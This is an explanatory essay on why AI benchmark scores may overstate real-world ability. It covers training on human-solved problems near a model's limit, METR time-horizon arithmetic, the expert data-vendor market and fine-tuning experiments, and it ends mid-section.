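# Training AI on human-solved problems near the limit of its ability, and the gap between benchmark scores and real ability

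## The concern and the arithmetic of a constant gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be mathematics problems, exam questions or programming tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Forecasters draw trend lines through them to estimate when AI will be able to do work that people now do. Both practices depend on the assumption that a model with a higher score is also better at tasks outside the benchmark.

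Whether that holds depends partly on how the model learned. Language models first learn to predict a very large body of text (pre-training), then train further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, which people often write for this training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a task, often many times, and an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests or a comparison with a known final answer, marks each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever led to success.

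Developers have to choose the tasks for fine-tuning. If they choose tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, scores may rise faster than ability on other work.

### From failed problems to rising scores

At any given time, a model solves some problems almost always, others almost never, and a band in between only sometimes. Researchers locate this band with a reliability threshold, the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen value, often 50%. Developers have good reason to train near that threshold, because the model has little left to learn from easier problems and succeeds too rarely on much harder ones. They pay skilled people to solve problems the model fails, or to write new ones that can be checked automatically, and train the model on the results. Benchmark makers look for problems in the same band, since a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish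 between models. Benchmark scores then rise, but performance on work that resembles neither the training problems nor the test may rise much less.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks near the edge of current ability, which models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. METR also notes that any task a computer can grade can be used for training, and that AI developers train heavily on such tasks, which is a reason to expect benchmark scores to overstate real-world performance. To avoid this with a gradable benchmark, a test maker has to build more realistic tasks than the AI developers' own training teams build, which METR considers hard.

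*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, points out that a developer could pay data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to supply more tasks like METR's, because METR had published descriptions of them. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. Developers have other reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, and METR's test contains many of these, so the effect could arise even if no one intended to improve a score.

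Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, described how training could lead to weak results outside the tests in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Pre-training took in all the data there was, so nobody had to think hard about which data to use. Reinforcement learning requires people to choose the training tasks, and Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing new ones. These teams want the scores to look good on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests, probably without meaning to. Sutskever compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career.

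Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation for why models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. The evidence, which concerned the models of 2025, was anecdotal (what people in the industry say, and a coding model that fixes one bug by bringing back another). Patel replied that if contest problems do not teach good judgment about a codebase, developers can add training tasks that do. With enough variety in training tasks, a model would need less transfer, which is improvement on tasks that differ from those it trained on.

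The reply is strongest for tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The article says the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

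### Contamination, training for the test, and ordinary learning

A model's benchmark score can rise because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in its training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), Heiner, from the data vendor Surge, argued at the AI Engineer World's Fair that developers must work actively to keep public test questions out of the large volumes of data they take in. Surge sells fresh, expert-made data and gains if buyers worry about contamination, but the mechanism is plausible for any test whose answers are on the open web. The usual defence is a held-out set of test items, which the benchmark's owner keeps from developers so that nobody can train on them.

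Training for the test means training on the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and insist that it is not malpractice. It still makes comparisons between models unreliable. As Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) also stress in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, models have had different amounts of preparation for any given test, so the better score may belong to the better-prepared model. A held-out set does not prevent this, because its new questions are still of the type the model has practised.

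Ordinary learning also raises scores, and nobody should object when a model does better on chemistry exams because it has learned more chemistry. But training that teaches chemistry may look the same as training for the test. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 solved chemistry problems. If the next model is better at exam-style questions and also more useful to chemists in the laboratory, it has learned chemistry. If it improves only on the questions, the developer has trained for the test. Inspecting the purchased problems would not show which of these happened, but a trial on laboratory work might. Most real cases presumably fall somewhere in between.

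A longer benchmark does not help either. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write that nearly all reported scores rely on a model of measurement that psychologists developed for human tests: observed score = true score + random error. The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so it shrinks as the number of questions grows. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate the assumption of random error, because phrasing, settings and context shift their results systematically. Preparation for a type of question also shifts results systematically. It changes the score on every question of that type in the same direction, so averaging over more of them does not remove the effect.

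### The gap as a ratio

Estimating the size of the resulting error requires a common measure for benchmarks and real work. The most widely used candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours, and the model usually finishes much sooner than the person would.

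METR obtains the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the formula in a March 2026 note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions amounts to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

where L is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At L = h the rate is one half. Setting the rate to 80% and solving for L gives h / 4^(1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. At 98%, a level that some tasks need before automation is worthwhile, the same formula gives one forty-ninth. METR warns against leaning on the curve that far out, and says that horizons at 99% reliability cannot be estimated at all without much larger and better benchmarks. Even so, the algebra shows that a horizon means little without its success rate.

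Now let B be the task length that a benchmark score implies, and R the length that the same model manages in real work at the same success rate. The benchmark gap, the difference between the ability a score suggests and the ability shown on real work, then becomes a ratio:

g = B / R

A gap above 1 does not prove that a model was trained for the test. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and well specified, and they require no prior knowledge of a particular codebase. A model could find real jobs harder just because they lack these features. The concern about targeted training is mainly a reason to expect g to grow.

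Suppose B grows exponentially and doubles every D months, so that B(t) = B(0) × 2^(t/D). If g is constant, then

R(t) = B(t) / g = B(t − D × log₂ g)

Real ability (R) today equals what benchmark ability (B) was D × log₂ g months ago. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, R is a line parallel to B and shifted to the right. Under the constant-gap assumption, that the gap on a stated scale does not change over time, a forecaster can therefore keep the slope of the benchmark trend and add a fixed delay.

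Take a model with B = 16 hours, g = 4 and a doubling time of 4 months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. Then R is 4 hours, and since log₂ 4 = 2, real work lags by two doublings, or 8 months. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. R needs log₂(167/4), or about 5.4, doublings to grow from 4 hours to 167, which takes 21.5 months. The benchmark horizon reaches 167 hours after 13.5 months, 8 months earlier.

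If g itself doubles every year, R's growth rate is B's minus g's. B grows by 1/4 of a doubling per month and g by 1/12, so R grows by 1/6 of a doubling per month and doubles only every 6 months. The same 5.4 doublings then take about 32 months.

| Months from now | B (hours) | R if g stays at 4 (hours) | g if it doubles yearly | R if g doubles yearly (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
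| 12 | 128 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 256 | 16 | 64 |
| 36 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 32 | 256 |

B follows the same path in both cases, so fitting the benchmark trend, however carefully, cannot distinguish them. If g doubled every 4 months, R would stay at 4 hours while the benchmark horizon kept growing. Assuming a constant gap can also make the forecast too slow. If broader and more realistic training halved g every year, R would double every 3 months and reach a working month in about 16 months.

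Small, steady errors matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. At 4 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a delay of just under 5 months. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which is the one bias that might change the slope and that ErnestScribbler could not test. That error would grow with task length, as a widening g does.

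METR has always put more weight on the slope of the trend than on any single model's time horizon. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

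A constant ratio gives a constant delay only while the doubling time stays the same. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the delay is 14 months if the doubling time is 7 months, and 8 months if it is 4. If AI progress speeds up and the ratio doesn't change, performance on real work lags by less time.

### Which scale the gap is constant on

Most benchmarks report percentages, and a gap in percentage points cannot stay constant if models keep improving. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark and 40% on real tasks of the same length, and a later model scores 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points both times. Once the benchmark score reaches 100%, any further progress on real tasks narrows the gap. Benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. A participant in a discussion published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks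 AI progress, said that most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two. When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, scores drop, and the gap in points can shrink or even change sign although no model has changed.

The gap grows when the same figures are expressed as odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The first model's odds are 1.5 on the benchmark and 0.67 on real work, a ratio of 2.25. The later model's odds are 9 and 2.33, a ratio of about 3.9. With β = 1 in METR's formula, these are also the ratios of the horizons, so a gap that stayed constant in percentage points grew from 2.25 to about 3.9 as a ratio of task lengths. Similarly, a gap that is constant as a ratio can grow in hours. In the table's constant-gap case, the difference between B and R grows from 12 hours to 96 hours in a year.

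None of these scales is the true one, because AI capability has no natural unit. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an IQ of zero would not mean zero intelligence, and that a chess player with double your rating is not twice as good at chess. A higher benchmark score is evidence of a better model, but it doesn't show how much better, because practical importance could rise with the score in almost any way. The first non-zero score might be the breakthrough, or a model might be useless until it scores 99.9%.

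Saying that one time horizon is twice as long as another is meaningful, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how scores are converted to hours. The same commenter noted that three leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored roughly 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The same progress could be described as a tripling of ability or a gain of nine points. A METR employee replied in the same thread that the exponential trend is a fact about the data and does not depend on the particular curve, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. That answers the charge that the curve-fitting creates the trend, but leaves open whether hours are the right unit for ability.

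Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and the relation was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A gap of g = 4 would have meant almost no difference in difficulty between 5 and 20 minutes, but it means a substantial one between 4 and 16 hours. For models whose horizons run to hours, the ratio seems a reasonable choice, at least within the range of task lengths covered.

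R also has no single value, because horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task, as Epoch AI has emphasised. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A value of g therefore applies only to one benchmark paired with one kind of work.

The delay in months depends less on the choice of unit. Redrawing both curves in points, odds or the logarithm of hours, with the same conversion for each, changes their heights but not the horizontal distance between them. A forecaster who cares about dates can measure the time between models first reaching a given level on a benchmark and reaching it in real work. Finding out whether this delay is growing takes at least two such measurements, at different levels of difficulty.

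## Paid experts and the problems models almost solve

Developers pay people to write problems that their models fail. Journalists have documented much of this trade, including the products, the pay and some of the instructions to the writers, but they have found out far less about why developers buy one kind of task over another. This matters because the gap between benchmark scores and real ability ought to narrow if the tasks are modelled on customers' work and widen if they are modelled on public tests.

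### What the suppliers sell

Training early chatbots mainly required people's opinions. Contractors rated a chatbot's answers, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and training rewarded the chatbot for answers with high predicted ratings. Scale AI supplied many of the contractors' ratings, according to *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article in The Verge, while a newer company, Surge AI, quietly grew.

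*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine drawing on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that ratings had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore set out to create comparable checks for other professions, and together paid billions of dollars to people who could write down what a good piece of work contains.

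Some people write requests and a checklist, which the industry calls a rubric, for marking the answers. Others write the ideal answer, known as the "golden output", or write out every step towards it as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. Ideal answers and written-out reasoning suit supervised fine-tuning, since the model can imitate them. Rubrics suit reinforcement learning because a second model can use them to mark as many attempts as the developer likes.

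Suppliers also sell training environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a bug in it, along with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI, found that one copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Mechanize, a startup, builds a small number of detailed environments for coding and other tasks. According to Dataconomy, it reportedly works with Anthropic and offers engineers up to $500,000 a year.

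Dzieza describes how some environments at Mercor begin as role play, in which teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers invent a company and spend days producing a hundred or more of its documents. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails. One project is named Management Consulting World No. 133, which suggests there may be hundreds of these invented companies.

### Pay and volume

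Mercor's accounts give the best indication of how much of this work is done. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At $86 an hour, the average Fortune (2026) found on Mercor's website, that would buy nearly 5 million hours of work in six months. This estimate could be well off, since the average is Mercor's own figure and rates vary enormously. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, gives a range of $20 to $185 an hour at Mercor and up to $1,000 at Surge for startup chief executives and venture capitalists.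 Dzieza found that some 5,000 people labelled Instagram videos at $21 an hour on a Mercor project for Meta, until Mercor ended the project and offered the same job at $16.

Investors expect the market to grow. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge and $2.2 billion for Turing.

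Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of environments at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare tasks at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. People often quote this as money Anthropic spent, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated its actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, though growing fast. Both sums are small beside the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as a projection for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

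### OpenAI's former bankers

The best-documented purchase of expert work is OpenAI's Project Mercury. Citing internal documents and a person familiar with the work, El Chmouri (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were building financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took tests on financial statements and on modelling. Those who passed were expected to deliver one Excel model a week, for example for a stock market flotation or a restructuring, with a plainly worded prompt asking for it. The instructions covered margin widths and which percentages to italicise. A reviewer sent back corrections, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems.

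The bankers wrote the kind of work that a junior analyst produces, and the stated aim was for the AI to take over that work. Nothing in the report suggests that they had to find problems that defeated the AI. OpenAI said only that it uses experts, whom outside suppliers recruit and pay, to "improve and evaluate" its models in different fields. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays a similar report about Juilliard students who were teaching a model to compose music. Few forecasters follow a benchmark for composing, so a wish for better scores is a poor explanation for that purchase. In both cases, the more likely motive is to build a product that people will pay for. But that is an inference, and the bankers' spreadsheets could also improve a model's results on any finance test.

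### Tasks that must defeat the model

Other projects do require problems that the model fails. Dzieza reports that developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests their AI can't yet handle, so suppliers ask for "stumpers", which make the current model fail. A retail expert who wrote stumpers was at first allowed eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. The expert eventually asked two chatbots how to word a request so that they couldn't answer it. Some of what buyers believe is human expertise in these datasets may therefore come partly from chatbots.

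Recruiters openly ask for problems that models can't solve. In the job advertisement *Humanity's Finest*, Scale's Outlier platform sought experts to write problems beyond doctoral level "that current state-of-the-art LLMs cannot correctly solve", for datasets it would offer to leading AI laboratories. Mercor's company profile *Meet Marc* features a financial adviser who takes pride in every model failure. Mercor has an interest in telling that story, but it matches what workers told Dzieza.

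The *Project Proctor Fellow Onboarding Playbook* gives the most exact version. It is a set of contractor instructions on a personal website, so its origin is uncertain. The contractor writes a question with one checkable answer, and two models each try it twice. For the task to be acceptable, each model must fail at least once and at least one of the four attempts must succeed, however hard the question is.

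These tasks become harder to write as models improve. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (Palazzolo, The Information, 2025), a linguistics expert described finding three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but only one or two a week with GPT-5. This is one person's experience in one field. If it is typical, the price of finding a task the model fails doubled in about a year, even at the same hourly rate.

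### Why success has to be possible but uncertain

The requirement for at least one success comes from how reinforcement learning works. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times. A grader gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the algorithm compares each grade with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. Training then makes attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no grade differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

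Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All k pass with probability p^k, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | Mixed group, k = 8 | Mixed group, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
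| 98% | 15% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a success rate of 2%, then, 85% of groups of eight attempts use computing power without teaching the model anything. Barber and Denain quote an estimate by Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per reinforcement learning task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Several of their interviewees wanted a minimum success rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These two rules roughly agree because, as the table shows, a model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts, on average, to produce its first success.

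The formula treats pass rates of 30% and 70% the same, but buyers don't. One interviewee suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A mix of passes and failures shows that the model still has something to learn from a task, but not how much, and at 70% most of the improvement has already happened. The same person would include some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because practice on easier tasks can bring them within the model's reach.

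Human solutions matter most when the model's success rate is lowest. More attempts don't help at 0% and help only slowly at 2%, but a worked solution supplies the missing success. The model can first learn to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning. If that raises the success rate from 0% to 5%, a third of the groups of eight attempts become useful, and at 30% nearly all do. A solution also proves that the task is possible. Without one, a 0% success rate may just mean that the task is broken, so one founder wants a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer.

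When a model solves a task in about half of its attempts, it produces correct solutions itself, and developers need only a reliable grader. Some developers also use these solutions for supervised fine-tuning. Expert time is therefore most useful on tasks that the model nearly always fails, and these tasks get harder with each new model.

### The same range in benchmarks

Benchmark makers, including METR, also look for tasks in this range. Scale has recruited people to write problems both for benchmarks and for datasets used by AI developers. In *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, Outlier sought problems at master's and doctoral level "that current AI models cannot solve correctly" for Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert questions that Scale helped make. The advertisement for *Humanity's Finest*, which supplied the developers' datasets, used nearly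 the same words but specified a different level.

A model that fails a question once may still be able to solve it some of the time. If it solves a question 30% of the time, it fails a single try 70% of the time and two tries in a row 49% of the time. A benchmark made of questions a model has just failed therefore includes some that the same model would sometimes get right. These are also the questions the model would learn the most from in reinforcement learning, so scores on such a benchmark can rise quickly from a low start.

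Tasks can be similarly difficult but differ in content. A model may have a 10% success rate on both a flotation spreadsheet and a chemistry question, and practice on one may not help with the other. The concern about training for the test applies when the training tasks are the same kind as the test's, and there is more direct evidence of this. According to Barber and Denain, Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One of their interviewees thought the best people to write training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used." Many early coding environments had the same form as SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. OpenAI also paid for an actual benchmark, FrontierMath, which tests mathematics.

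The tasks developers have bought more recently look less like tests and more like real work. Environment builders told Barber and Denain that coding tasks were starting to include the issue trackers and code-sharing tools engineers use at work, and that demand was growing fast for office tasks such as expense reports and customer records. One founder thought mathematics tasks were easy to produce but less useful for improving other abilities. If developers buy more of these work tasks, training will move towards paid work faster than the well-known benchmarks do, and the gap between scores and real ability could narrow. But copies of office software can differ from the real software, and one researcher complained that many sellers throw together a buggy website that is useless for training.

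Test makers also struggle to keep up with the cost. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) estimates that a good coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks costs $15 million, assuming 60 hours per task and engineers paid $500,000 a year. Replacing a third of the tasks each year, as models master them, adds $5 million annually. Heiner's employer, Surge, profits when people believe that good tests are expensive. Still, $15,000 per task is at least seven times what most training tasks cost, so a fixed budget buys far more training tasks than test tasks. One environment seller interviewed by Barber and Denain estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

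### One failure at a time

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a developer can reach general ability by buying the missing skills one at a time. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed cites Mechanize's description of its method, in which one engineer spends a week building one environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. In Reed's view, models become good at what they have practised, and for most jobs the practice material does not exist. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for negotiation or raising investment it has mostly descriptions and advice. Reed likens training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

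Reed argues that simulation does not solve this, because a simulator would have to know in advance how customers, voters or rivals will react, and that information comes only from dealing with them. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would raise its scores without a matching gain in ability outside it, so g in the constant-gap calculation would grow. Reed concludes that progress will depend on putting AI to work across the economy and learning from the results, not that it will stop.

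Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has responded to a similar argument, that paying experts to cover one skill after another repeats the hand-built "expert systems" of earlier decades. Kokotajlo agrees that much progress comes from data but thinks that progress still counts. AI companies find valuable skills that their models lack, build training data for them, and include it in the next big training run. Repeating this often enough might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models go on learning far less efficiently than people. Models that write code can also take over parts of the process, which makes each round cheaper. Models already improve somewhat at things nobody trained them for, and Kokotajlo gives the example of Claude's progress at the video game Pokémon. Kokotajlo did not claim to know which side was right, and asked for figures on what it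 would cost to treat every major job as developers have treated coding.

At known prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or about 600 to 6,000 for each of some 800 occupations. Mechanize's method is more expensive. An engineer on $500,000 a year costs about $10,000 a week, so if each failure takes a week to fix, a billion dollars fixes 100,000 failures, or 125 per occupation. A company that spends $19 billion a year on research computing could afford either method. Nobody outside the companies knows whether 125 repairs, or 6,000 tasks, would make a model a competent accountant. Kokotajlo's process could work at these prices if each repair also fixes a hundred related failures, but if each repair fixes only one, there may always be more failures to fix.

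Reed's strongest evidence is that, after more than a year of heavy reinforcement learning, no company had shown convincingly that it generalises. That carries limited weight, since companies keep their training data secret and could hardly prove generalisation without revealing it. The account of one engineer and one week also comes from a firm that sells such work and has a strong incentive to stress how much of it there is. Kokotajlo's process has a weak point in its first step, finding the missing skill. If developers look for failures in customers' work, each round should close part of the gap, and real ability would trail benchmark scores by roughly the time between noticing a failure and training on it. If they look for failures in benchmark results, the same process would widen the gap.

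### Private tests and what outsiders can check

Developers have their own reasons to avoid overfitting, which is improvement on particular tasks that does not extend to others. A model that does well only on tests disappoints its buyers. Developers could detect overfitting with a private test, by checking whether scores rise from one model to the next on the public test but not on the private one.

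There is good evidence that developers commission tests. OpenAI mentioned evaluation as well as improvement in its statement about the bankers, and environment sellers receive requests for benchmarks. Buyers can also pay for exclusivity, which two founders independently said costs four to five times the normal price. Exclusivity at least stops competitors from training on the tasks, which a developer may be using as a private test.

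There is much less evidence that developers keep such tests strictly apart from their own training. Showing this would require records of which tasks were used for training and which for testing, and few people outside the companies could see them. The workers Dzieza describes knew the buyer only as "the client", often had no idea what a project was for, and risked dismissal for discussing it. The sellers know little more. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation, the founder said that would be hard to answer. Developers are also moving more of this work in-house, partly to keep their priorities confidential.

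Even a test that is not used in training can closely resemble the training tasks, because the same suppliers often make both. Foody presents it as an advantage that Mercor uses the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods for AI developers and for other businesses. If the people who wrote the training tasks also wrote the test, in the same style and with the same kind of rubric, it would detect memorised answers but would be unlikely to detect that a model had learned what Mercor's experts tend to ask.

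Private testing can also serve marketing. Heiner cites research on LM Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous models. The research found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 and had not disclosed this. A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best result gets a higher score without a better model. Outsiders could learn more if developers published the results of several successive models on the same private test alongside the public scores, and let an independent group confirm that the questions had stayed out of training.

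## Fine-tuning experiments: does practice on hard problems carry over?

Outside researchers can run a small version of the trial that developers keep private. They fine-tune an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on a known set of problems. They compare its scores before and after training, both on tests that resemble the training problems and on tests that don't. If scores rise much more on the similar tests, the training has widened the gap between benchmark performance and other ability.

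Few of these experiments use solutions written by people. In most, a stronger model wrote the solutions, which costs far less and affects the result.

### A thousand problems the model had failed

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were mathematics problems from the web, and the rest included old competition papers, science olympiads and a doctoral qualifying exam. After removing badly formatted items, they gave the questions to two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and discarded every question that either model answered correctly. They sampled the remaining 24,496 across fields, favouring problems with long solutions, until they had 1,000. They had already set aside 384 of the 1,000 as good enough to skip the later filters, so not all of the final set were questions that both models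 had got wrong.

Google's Gemini wrote the solutions, including the reasoning, and an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of them correct. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these solutions in 26 minutes on 16 processors.

The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Its score on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, rose from 84.0% to 92.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Adding the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped made it continue, and raised the three scores to 56.7%, 93.0% and 59.6%.

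Without the "Wait" trick, the model's odds of answering correctly rose 2.7-fold on AIME, 2.4-fold on MATH-500 and 1.4-fold on GPQA. The model therefore improved most on the kind of problem that dominated its training. GPQA is not fully independent of the training material, since the pool also contained physics, chemistry and biology questions.

It is less clear that choosing hard problems caused the gain. Training on a thousand problems drawn at random from the pool gave 36.7% on AIME and 52.0% on GPQA, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and 58.1%. The selected set gave 50.0% on AIME, which suggests careful selection did nearly as well as using everything. But that is only four AIME problems more than the random set, and the confidence interval for the GPQA difference between the two sets included zero. The selected set was also more varied than the random one, so the comparison doesn't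 isolate the effect of difficulty.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model could already reason after pre-training and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. The high share of wrong solutions fits that view, because a model can learn to work at length and check itself from a solution that ends in a mistake, but it can't learn much correct mathematics from one. Expert knowledge of tax law may be harder to teach with a thousand examples.

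### When people wrote the solutions

The training data most like what developers buy is in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026). The study used 417 old AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed in all 32 attempts, with solutions that volunteers had posted on a mathematics website. Reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from such problems, and when Mendes and colleagues tried it, the model became less likely to find a correct answer in repeated attempts at the test problems.

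Imitating the human solutions directly also failed. People write solutions for readers who can fill in missing steps, such as the algebra behind "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". They leave out the false starts and corrections that a reasoning model relies on. A model that copies this style learns to skip steps it needs.

Mendes and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each solution. A copy of the model, with the human solution in view, worked through the problem as if solving it unaided and filled in the missing steps. This created another problem, because a copy that knows the answer can bend its argument to reach it. They added a second copy that saw only the intermediate results, without the reasoning between them, and trained the model to minimise

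D(model, copy with full solution) − γ × D(model, copy with results only)

where D measures how differently two models predict the next piece of text, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the model towards the full reasoning. The second pushes it away from jumping between known results.

This method raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts by up to 31%, and it also helped on tests harder than the training problems. In a second experiment, two Qwen3 models trained on 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Mendes and colleagues also report gains on GPQA's science questions after training on mathematics alone.

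Counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds is generous, since single-attempt accuracy on the harder mathematics tests was only about 5%. Someone who asks once, or can't tell which of 128 answers is right, would notice little benefit. A developer could still use reinforcement learning to build on those rare successes.

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the same two approaches and found the same result. Training on raw human solutions gave much weaker results, immediately and after reinforcement learning, than letting the model write its own reasoning with part of the solution in view. An expert's solution seems to work better as a hint than as text to copy, so how well it carries over depends partly on how the developer processes it, which the price of a task doesn't indicate.

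### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, designed two tasks whose rules they could change after training. In a card game, the model had to use the values of four cards to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and was then tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained on compass directions such as "north", then had to answer with relative directions such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also changed what the model saw, testing it on red cards after training it on black ones, and in cities around the world after training it in New York.

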